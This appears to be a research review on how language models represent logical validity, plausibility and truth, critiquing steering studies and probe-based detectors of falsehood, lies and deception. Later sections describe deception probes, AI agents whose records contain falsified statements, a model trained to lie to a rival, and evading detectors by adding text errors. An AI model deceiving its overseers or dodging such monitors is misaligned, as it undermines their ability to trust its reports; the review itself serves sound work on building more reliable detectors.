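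Adding the plausibility vector could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where both kinds of steering were highly effective. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, steering changed at most about half the verdicts.

Models with more similar vectors tended to be more biased. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the researchers estimated that a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity goes with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.101, and all 57 combinations come from the same ten models.

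Chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity of the vectors. This result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that similar vectors cause the bias, because it shows that they are not enough to produce a large one.

### A correction that moves the errors

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it at one layer while the model judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%.

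These figures imply that the correction mostly redistributed the model's errors, making it less biased but hardly better at logic. Adding half the content effect to the overall average gives the average accuracy on arguments where logic and plausibility agree, which fell from 99% to 86%. Subtracting half the content effect gives the average accuracy on arguments where they conflict, which rose from 64% to 79%.

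The reported improvement is much larger in Qwen3-14B, where the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. But the study's main table also lists 96.70% as the model's accuracy with chain of thought and no correction. (A fuller table lists 98.47%, the figure used above.) The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the accuracy gain is uncertain. The reported content effect doesn't match the chain-of-thought value in either table.

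The correcting vector also contains more than the difference between validity and truth. One task presents a whole argument and the other a single statement, and the model has to answer with different words in each. Adding the vector might work by making the model treat the question more like a logic problem.

### Conflation or a shared "yes"

The content effect shows that plausibility influences verdicts about validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that models conflate validity and plausibility because they represent them similarly. They suggest the similarity comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises, but they don't test this.

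The validity and plausibility vectors might instead be similar because both contain a signal for giving an affirmative answer. The activations come from late layers, just before the model writes "valid" or "true". Suppose an activation has one number for leaning towards yes, another for whether the conclusion follows, and a third for whether a statement is true. The validity vector could be (1, 1, 0) and the plausibility vector (1, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, within the range the study found, even though separate numbers represent validity and truth. Adding either vector would also push the answers on both tasks towards yes, which could explain why each vector works on the other task.

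The two controls show that two vectors don't become similar merely because both come from a choice between two labels. The control about categories uses the same nouns as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary isn't enough to make the vectors similar either.

The two controls don't rule out an affirmative axis, because neither has a clear "yes" at the positive end of its vector. "Hypernym" and "hyponym", the labels for broader and narrower categories, are about equally neutral. The harm prompt asks the model to say "harmful" if a condition holds and "harmless" otherwise, but the harm vector points from harmful to harmless. A signal for "the condition holds" would make the harm vector's cosine with the validity vector negative, a signal for approval would make it positive, and the two effects could cancel.

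*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) provides independent evidence for such an axis in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the ten models. Lu, Song and Wang asked the model whether it supported 175 statements about values, such as one on legal abortion, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. They then had it judge facts about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b". The statements' positions along the value direction correlated at 0.995 with their positions along a separately fitted truth direction.

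That figure may overstate how similar the two directions are. If the activations form one tight cluster for true statements and another for false ones, positions along any two directions that separate the clusters will correlate strongly. The steering results are more convincing. Moving activations along the value direction changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

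*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that models steered along truth directions sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" when the researchers did not restrict the output. This suggests that the directions encode something more general than the English words "yes" and "no", though it could be either truth or agreement.

Another problem is that Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped arguments by the models' own biased verdicts. If each combination of validity and truth were equally common, 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid when answering directly would have true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it classified as invalid. With correct labels, both shares would be 50%. The validity vector therefore probably includes some of the difference between true and false conclusions. This could also help explain why more biased models have more similar vectors, since the bias could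 cause the similarity instead of the reverse. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors remained similar under chain of thought, even though the bias almost disappeared.

Even with correct labels, a vector might still reflect the model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied four chat models' answers to questions about mathematics and films. After each answer, the model had to judge whether the answer was correct. Lu compared correct answers that the model confidently judged wrong with wrong answers that it confidently judged correct, such as 14 × 14 = 197.

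In all eight tests, a difference vector fitted only on correct and incorrect answers in one subject ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the correct answers in the other, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.87. A vector that tracked correctness should have ranked the correct answers higher. The activations came from before the model had to judge its answer, so the signal doesn't depend on a yes-or-no question. The tests used selected cases of confident disagreement, so they don't show how often ordinary truth probes follow the model's verdict.

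Researchers could test for conflation more clearly by having the models answer X for valid and Y for invalid, then reversing the letters for half the questions. If the two vectors remained similar, the similarity couldn't come from the words "valid" and "true". To separate validity from agreement, researchers would also need a control task with yes-or-no answers, such as judging whether a number is even. If the control's vector resembled the validity vector as closely as the plausibility vector does, a shared signal for agreement would explain the result.

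### Steering towards formal validity

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the models' verdicts rather than explain the bias. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling logical templates with nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Linear probes read both validity and plausibility most accurately about three quarters of the way through the network. Some of the implausible premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions", are closer to nonsense than to ordinary falsehood.

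Their steering vector is the average activation for correct verdicts minus the average for wrong ones. They added the vector, scaled by factors between −3 and 3, and reported the best result for each model. The table shows results for five of the eight models, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after | Best multiple |
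|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

For two models, the best multiple of the vector was negative, so moving activations away from those behind correct verdicts improved the results. This is easier to explain if the vector mainly shifts the verdict than if it represents sound reasoning. Valentino and colleagues found that negative multiples generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive ones raised it on invalid arguments, as we would expect if they pushed the model towards answering "valid" and "invalid" respectively.

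Steering towards "invalid" can also lower their measure of the content effect, given here in percentage points, without changing the model's sensitivity to plausibility. Half of the measure is the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A general tendency to answer "valid" creates such a gap, and the steering reduces it. The values are therefore not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues.

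A more selective method gave better evidence that models represent validity itself. For each new argument, it found the training arguments with the most similar activations and checked whether most were valid. It then set the sign of the steering vector to push the model towards the majority's label, valid or invalid. In Llama 3.2 3B, which had not responded to a fixed vector, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6% and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0.

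The activations therefore contained information about validity that the model's answers did not fully reflect. Plausibility can't easily explain this, because the dataset varies plausibility and validity separately. However, the researchers built all the arguments from a limited set of templates, so the method may have detected familiar patterns without the model working out whether each conclusion followed.

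Steering had mixed results on other reasoning tasks. On ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, fixed steering raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B but lowered it from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains small networks to turn the activation for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" into the one for "All X need Y".

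### Three ways a proof can fail

Mathematical proofs offer a stricter test than syllogisms about everyday things, because software can check them. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a theorem is a type and its proof is a program that must have that type. Lean can reject a proof because of a fault in the code or in the mathematics.

| Fault | Example | Is the mathematics sound? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof does not type-check | A correct proof supplies a whole number where Lean expects a real number | Yes |
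| A step is invalid | "n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4" | No, since n could be 2 |
| The theorem is false | "Every odd number above 1 is prime" | No, since 9 is not prime |

An invalid step written in Lean also fails to type-check, so a rejection alone doesn't identify the fault. *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines mathematical reasoning with Lean, has a language model sort failed proofs into code errors and mathematical errors, with instructions to treat unclear cases as code errors. This rule is sensible for deciding what to repair, but the labels would be poor for training a probe, because some mathematical errors would be labeled as code errors.

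In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) examined how seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters process Lean proofs. The study treats tokens as points in a network, where more attention between two tokens means a stronger link, and measures how abruptly activations change between linked tokens. Activations changed more smoothly in valid proofs than in invalid ones, and a threshold on one such measure classified 83–86% of proofs correctly in cross-validation. A linear probe on activations reached an AUC of 0.949.

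People wrote all 154 valid proofs in the original dataset, and models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing who wrote a proof. To control for this, Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting the wrong lemma. This made the patterns significantly less smooth, so authorship can't explain the whole effect. In a smaller comparison of 16 sound and 16 unsound model-written proofs, all rejected by Lean, only one of the measures separated the groups significantly.

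Noël concludes that the measures follow logical coherence rather than acceptance by Lean. Lean rejected one correct proof, that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, because it ran out of time. The study relabelled such proofs as valid when the measures had already classified them as valid. This changed 33 to 51 labels depending on the model, even though every model processed the same proofs. The corrected labels therefore depend partly on the measures they are supposed to test. In an audit of 51 relabelled proofs, 14% were incomplete, and the model that wrote them had reported that it had failed.

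Noël also suggests that invalid steps in formal proofs often cause local syntax violations, which the measures detect. If so, the signal may partly reflect these violations instead of bad logic. The effect was much weaker for mathematical reasoning in ordinary English, where a wrong step usually leaves the grammar intact.

No published study seems to have compared a model's activations for type errors, invalid steps and false theorems in formal proofs. Noël's results show that a model's internal state differs between groups of good and bad proofs, but not which fault causes the difference.

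### Errors in reasoning steps

More studies have probed the reasoning that models write in ordinary language, but most label a whole solution as right or wrong by its final answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, predicted wrong answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-3B's activations with an AUC of 0.95. Activations from the first step alone gave an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step.

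This early signal may partly reflect how hard the problem is, as with the probes that predicted failure before any code was written. But even among solutions to the same problem, wrong ones scored higher than correct ones, so difficulty isn't the only factor. That comparison used only 18 problems in that model. Changing the activations along the probe's direction barely improved the answers, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how well the reasoning is going but doesn't control it.

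In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a solution goes wrong. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters restart their reasoning from many points in each failed solution. A solution is recoverable at a given point if the model has more than a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer from there. A sign error, for example, may leave a solution with almost no chance of success even if its approach is good.

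At both model sizes, no single probe in the tests located this step better than a rule that always guesses a late step based on the solution's length. In the larger model, a probe trained on final answers also missed 81% of the failures caused by one such step, because it scored those solutions as more likely to be right than wrong.

A model can correct an invalid step later, or take a valid step that doesn't lead to a solution, so the step at which recovery becomes unlikely isn't always invalid. For this reason, Subhnil and colleagues define their labels by the chance of success. Their negative result therefore doesn't rule out a signal for invalid steps.

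Two studies come closer to testing the steps themselves. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trained an autoencoder on whole steps instead of single tokens. Its features predicted whether a step was correct and whether it was logical, with accuracy at least 10% better than always guessing the more common label. This suggests both properties can be read from the features, but illogical steps are often also incorrect, so a single signal could predict both.

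*Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting* (Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues, 2025) examined features for logical inconsistencies, false facts and arithmetic mistakes. These categories are close to the distinction between invalid and false, though the researchers call their work an initial step.

Researchers could use formal proofs to vary falsehood, invalidity and ill-formedness separately. A false theorem has no valid proof from true assumptions, but researchers could add a false assumption, such as "9 is prime". They could then derive the false conclusion "some prime is divisible by 3 and greater than 3", and Lean would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption. Comparing this proof with a valid proof of a true theorem would isolate falsehood. Researchers could add an invalid step or a type error to each proof to test the other two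 faults.

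## How detectors of falsehood, lies and errors respond to broken form

Researchers usually build detectors from clean, grammatical text. Real text contains typing errors, missing words and odd word order, and a detector that reacts to these will raise false alarms. Which alarms count as false depends on what the detector is meant to find.

### Falsehoods, lies and errors

Detectors can test for false statements, errors in a task, or lies, which contradict what the model represents as true. The three often occur together but don't have to.

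| The model holds that the capital is | Request | Answer | False? | Lie? | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Name the capital of Australia | "The capital is Sydney." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Name the capital of Australia | "The capital is Sydney." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Name the largest city in Australia | "The capital is Canberra." | No | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Pretend the capital is Sydney, then name it | "The capital is Sydney." | Yes | Disputed | No |

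Researchers disagree about whether the last row is a lie, because the model is only playing along. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, would count it as one. They compare each answer with the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. By contrast, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, count a detector's alerts on harmless role-play as mistakes.

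A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia could say "Canberra" to mislead. Bao and colleagues define lies as a subset of untruths, which would exclude this case because the statement is true. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the case by discarding questions that the assistant answers wrongly.

Detectors of falsehood, lies and errors in answers all target properties that don't depend on form. "The capital of Australia are Canberra" is ungrammatical, but its corrected version is true and answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" All three kinds of detector should therefore treat the ungrammatical sentence like the corrected one.

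### Truth probes on altered text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements remain separable when their form changes. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four collections of statements and question–answer pairs. They altered the text in five ways:

- one to five random changes to single characters
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5
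- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- negation
- translation into French or Spanish

For each altered version, they trained new probes on part of the data and tested them on the rest. They also measured the text's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text low probability. They then fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity. A negative slope means that true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose.

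The table shows the slopes for a small neural network used as a probe on five of the chat models.

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
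| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on simple statements was at least 0.96 before the changes and fell as the text became less probable. Linear probes gave similar slopes in that model. Lack of knowledge can't explain the decline, because the AUC fell at least as steeply when Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions that the model answered correctly.

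They suggest that larger models may be more fragile, but the slopes are weak evidence for this. They call the slopes standardized, but a standardized slope with one predictor can't be below −1, so the unit is unclear. Models also assign different perplexities to the same text. If AUC falls by the same amount in two models while perplexity rises by 40 in the first and 10 in the second, the second model's slope is four times as steep.

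A flat slope is also hard to interpret, because it can come from a probe that never worked. With linear probes, Gemma-3-4B has a slope of 0.00 and a standard error of 0.00 on all four collections, which is the result a probe would give if it always scored 0.5.

Some of the decline may come from changes in content. A random change to one letter can turn "The symbol for iron is Fe" into "The symbol for iron is Fr", which is false. If the sentence is still labeled "true", even a perfect truth probe will be marked wrong.

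The results for word order suggest that how unusual a text is matters more than whether it is ill-formed. Haller and colleagues regard sentences such as "Much to learn, you still have" as grammatical but rare. These sentences lowered the nonlinear probe's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B roughly in line with their perplexity, as typing errors and stray punctuation did. Translation was an exception, because it hardly changed perplexity but reduced AUC more. French and Spanish sentences aren't ill-formed, so the drop must have another cause, such as translation errors or weaker knowledge in those languages.

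Haller and colleagues refitted their probes on each altered version, so their study doesn't measure false alarms. A detector in use keeps the weights and threshold it learned earlier, usually from clean text. In the Denver example, when the axes for truth and form overlap, a new probe fitted on ungrammatical sentences perfectly separates "The city of Denver are in the United States" from "The city of Denver are in Vietnam", but the probe fitted on grammatical sentences wrongly flags the true one as well.

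No published study seems to have measured how often a truth probe fitted on clean statements labels true statements as false when they contain grammatical errors. Haller and colleagues' results suggest that adjusting the probe's threshold would not always fix this mislabeling, because in some models the truth signal itself becomes harder to detect.

### The effect of layer, task and instruction

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the task for a truth probe but left the text intact. They fitted linear probes at every layer of four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

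In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 of 32 onward. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

The early probes relied on a direction whose meaning reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a general direction, which works with or without "not", explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 to test this model on negation, and their probes beat chance on four of six topics. The failures on the other two might therefore be due to the choice of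 layer rather than the model.

A truth probe's response to bad grammar could depend on the layer in the same way. Grammar can be decoded from early layers, where truth probes are most likely to rely on surface features. Developers should therefore test for false alarms at the layer the detector will use.

Probes also had more trouble detecting truth when judging a statement took more steps. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes worked well on calculations with one operation but poorly on those with three.

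Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before statements of simple facts also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But the question didn't always hurt transfer. Probes fitted on one-step arithmetic had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple factual tasks without the question and 1.0 with it.

When a statement is malformed, the question "Is the following correct?" could be ambiguous, because "correct" can refer to the grammar or the facts. "Is the following statement true or false?" is less ambiguous. Poulis and colleagues found that different questions gave similar directions, but all their statements were well-formed. Testing both questions on true but ungrammatical statements would show whether the wording affects how often they are wrongly flagged as false.

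Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied errors in models' own answers instead of the truth of given statements. They fitted linear classifiers on seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics, using three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers transferred between some general-knowledge datasets but usually not between subjects. A classifier trained on six datasets didn't work well on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted combination of the six separate classifiers.

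They also fitted classifiers that use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation. Most pairs of these classifiers shared less than 15% of their numbers. But when several numbers carry the same information, this kind of fitting tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two classifiers can use different numbers to detect the same signal.

The title overstates the geometric result too. Azizian and colleagues call directions with a cosine below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The failure to transfer is stronger evidence that the classifiers depend on the task. A single classifier trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than seven separate ones, so a detector can cover several tasks if its training data includes them.

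### Where truth probes carry over

Bao and colleagues found that probes fitted on simple factual statements transferred much better. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though generally less well with "or". They worked on trivia and exam questions without further training, and generally had a higher AUC on the exam questions than probes fitted on exam questions.

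Wrong answers earlier in the prompt also had little effect on the probes. Bao and colleagues placed five worked examples before each exam question, and the probes performed nearly the same when three examples had wrong answers as when all five were right. The probes were therefore responding to the final answer rather than to the text as a whole.

They also used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The model answered 55.29% of the questions correctly. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were right. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones. It would be useful for choosing which answers to double-check, but it still accepted most of the wrong ones.

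The three studies' results on negation agree more than their conclusions suggest. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer in the middle layers, Bao and colleagues found it in more capable models, and Haller and colleagues found no loss from negation when they refitted their probes. A model can therefore represent truth consistently across a change in wording even if a probe on the wrong layer fails.

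Context can also strengthen the truth signal. In four models with up to 12 billion parameters, Adarsh and colleagues found that adding a relevant passage generally moved the activations for true and false answers further apart, though it changed the direction between them.

These favourable results all come from well-formed text. They make it plausible that a truth probe could also tolerate bad grammar, but they don't test whether it does.

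### Lie detectors and formatting rules

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the closest existing test of form against truth. They asked a model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer that broke this rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should score the correct answer higher.

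Their main test used 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions both as a normal assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In a harder version, the researchers placed both answers after the role instructions, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting those instructions.

The table shows the AUC of six of the probes in Llama-3.3-70B.

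| Probe fitted on | Answers after their own instructions | Both answers after the role's instructions | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
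| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.070 means the probe ranked the correct answer below the wrong one in 93% of comparisons. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on the formatting test. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked wrong answers above correct ones on some of the other tests, so its high score here does not show that it is reliable.

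These results show that breaking a rule can affect a probe's score more than truth does. Bad grammar may not have the same effect, because the rule about brackets came from the prompt, and a model trained to follow instructions may represent a broken instruction more strongly than a wrong verb form. The two answers in the example also end in different tokens, so a fair test has to vary which kind of bracket the rule requires.

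Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row. Its training data included yes-or-no questions with instructions to always answer wrongly. They labelled the right answers true and the wrong answers false, even though only the wrong answers obeyed the instructions. The probe was also unaffected by the bracket rule, which was not in its training data, so separating truth from obedience in one setting helped in another.

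This repair doesn't remove every unwanted influence on a probe. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the role's instructions.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's training data can cause such reversals. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With rivals, the true answer is always the opposite of the answer the task calls for. The two are the same with allies, so one can't tell from the probe's training data which of them it learned to read.

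A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. It also had about twice as much training data, so mixing the two kinds may not explain the whole improvement. Because the secret number appeared in the prompt, the probe could have been reading a stored copy of it.

Form and correctness are tied together in a similar way in code, where a program that doesn't parse always fails its tests.

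### Deception probes and their control data

Some detectors are designed to detect an intention to deceive rather than a false statement. Natarajan and colleagues studied a type of deception probe introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. They gave Gemma-2-9B each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and trained the probe to distinguish the two cases. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the completed statement was true.

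The original probe had done well on tests such as detecting hidden insider trading, with an AUC above 0.96. On the ten datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used, its AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose them after seeing the results.

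The probe also wrongly flagged honest text as deceptive, including many harmless pieces of fiction. In one example, the model had instructions to protect Boeing's reputation, even by leaving things out, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX. This case resembles the bracket test, because telling the truth went against the model's instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues used responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, as control data, and subtracted the median score on these responses from each probe's scores. They also fitted control probes for non-deceptive behaviour such as joking, role-play and asking for clarification. All their experiments were in English, and they don't describe any controls with typing errors, broken grammar or garbled text, so we don't know whether malformed text would raise the scores.

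Other lie detectors have the same gap. *Did you lie?* (2026) sets its probe's threshold to flag 1% of responses to Alpaca prompts. This fixes the false-alarm rate on responses of that kind, but the rate on malformed text could be much higher.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss most cases at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini-based AI agents carrying out tasks. The researchers replayed these records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to obtain activations. A probe for falsified statements had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the records containing falsified statements. With a threshold that flags 1%, it detected only 18.9%.

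### How malformed text affects false alarms

A hypothetical example shows how much a small amount of malformed text can matter. Suppose a probe checks 10,000 statements, of which 200 are false, 500 are true but malformed, and 9,300 are true and well-formed. The probe catches 90% of the false statements, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the well-formed true statements and 30% of the malformed ones.

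| Statements | Number | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| True and well-formed | 9,300 | 2% | 186 |
| True but malformed | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 516 |

Only 180 of the probe's 516 alerts (35%) are correct. Malformed statements make up 5% of the text but account for 45% of the false alarms. If no true statement were malformed, the probe would wrongly flag 2% of the 9,800 true statements, or 196, and 180 of its 376 alerts (48%) would be correct.

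The problem grows with the amount of malformed text. If 2,000 of the true statements were malformed instead of 500, only 19% of the alerts would be right. This could happen if a developer tested a detector on encyclopedia articles and then used it on hastily typed messages.

A developer who looked only at the overall AUC would probably miss this problem. Suppose that the detector ranks false statements correctly against well-formed true statements 98% of the time, but against malformed true statements only 80% of the time. The overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of true statements in each group, so it could still be 0.97 if few of the true statements are malformed.

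A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help either. If we apply *AgentDecept*'s detection rates to 200 false and 9,800 true statements, about 37% of the alerts would be right at a false-alarm rate of 2%. At 1%, only 28% would be right, because detections fall by two thirds while false alarms fall by half. This is a rough illustration, since the study measured detection per record and false alarms per turn.

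The 30% rate for malformed statements is invented. The true rate would be close to 2% if the model represents truth and form on separate axes, but it could be much higher. Developers have to measure it for each detector.

### Building and testing better detectors

The most useful step would be to build a test set that varies form and truth independently, with four versions of each fact: true and well-formed, true and malformed, false and well-formed, and false and malformed. Developers should report the share of each group that the detector flags, using the weights and threshold it will have when deployed. About 750 true but malformed statements would be enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within one percentage point.

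Such a test set can also separate the directions. Lu's study, which crossed correctness with the model's own judgement of its answers, provides a formula that would work for truth and form. If μ is the mean activation of each group, the truth vector is

θ = ½ [(μ(true, well-formed) − μ(false, well-formed)) + (μ(true, malformed) − μ(false, malformed))].

The formula averages the effect of truth over both kinds of form. This cancels the quantity described earlier, which is +1 when truth and form agree and −1 when they disagree, because that quantity increases the first difference by as much as it reduces the second.

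Researchers have used crossed designs for several pairs of properties, including truth with obedience (von Klinski and colleagues) and truth with the answer a task calls for (Jayabahu), but none of these studies crosses truth with grammar. A crossed design can also give disappointing results. In Lu's study, the vector for correctness did worse than chance when transferred between mathematics and films, in both directions and in all four models. The vector for the model's own judgement transferred every time.

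Developers can also add malformed statements, both true and false, to the training data. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Kumar in which adding training text in different styles fixed some failures of deception probes. This result and von Klinski and colleagues' repair suggest that varied training data helps, but neither shows how well it works for grammatical errors. The errors must not change what a statement claims, as "Fr" did for iron, or its label may be wrong.

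A separate check for form could identify statements on which the truth probe is unreliable. In the hypothetical example, suppose such a check finds 90% of the malformed statements and a program corrects them without changing their meaning. The truth probe then flags 2% of the 450 corrected statements and 30% of the 50 that the check missed, giving 24 false alarms instead of 150. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 35% to 46%.

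Developers can check form without a probe. A parser can determine exactly whether code follows a language's syntax, so they can run the correctness probe only on code that parses. English is harder to check, but an ordinary grammar checker might work better than Li and Kim's grammar probes, which were not very accurate even in strong models. Li and Kim and others have built form probes, but no published detector seems to combine one with a truth probe.

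Ignoring alerts on malformed text would hide false statements that are also malformed, and anyone could avoid detection by adding errors. Correcting the text also has a drawback for lie detection. The model never wrote the corrected version, so its activations on that version might not show the same signs of deception.

Another option is to remove the form direction from the truth probe, using the projection that Li and Kim applied to grammar vectors. In the Denver example with overlapping axes, the form vector is (1.2, 1.6). The projection changes the truth vector from (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96). With scores still measured from the midpoint (1, 0), both true sentences score 1.28 and both false ones score −1.28, so grammar no longer affects the classification. But the distance between true and false sentences along the probe's direction shrinks by a fifth, which makes the probe more sensitive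 to noise.

Researchers have tried related projections on deception probes, but none of these methods targets grammatical form. *Caught in the Act* (2025) repeatedly removes directions that predict deception, to find out how many there are. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests a similar method and one that separates a sentence's truth from whether it contains "not".

Finally, a detector could have another output class, so it doesn't have to call every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe did this for statements about invented things. A similar class for malformed text would prevent some false alarms, but a single label can't show that a statement is both malformed and false. With separate outputs for form and truth, the detector could still give a verdict on "The city of Denver are in Vietnam" while flagging the sentence as malformed, so a reviewer would know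 to treat the verdict with more caution.
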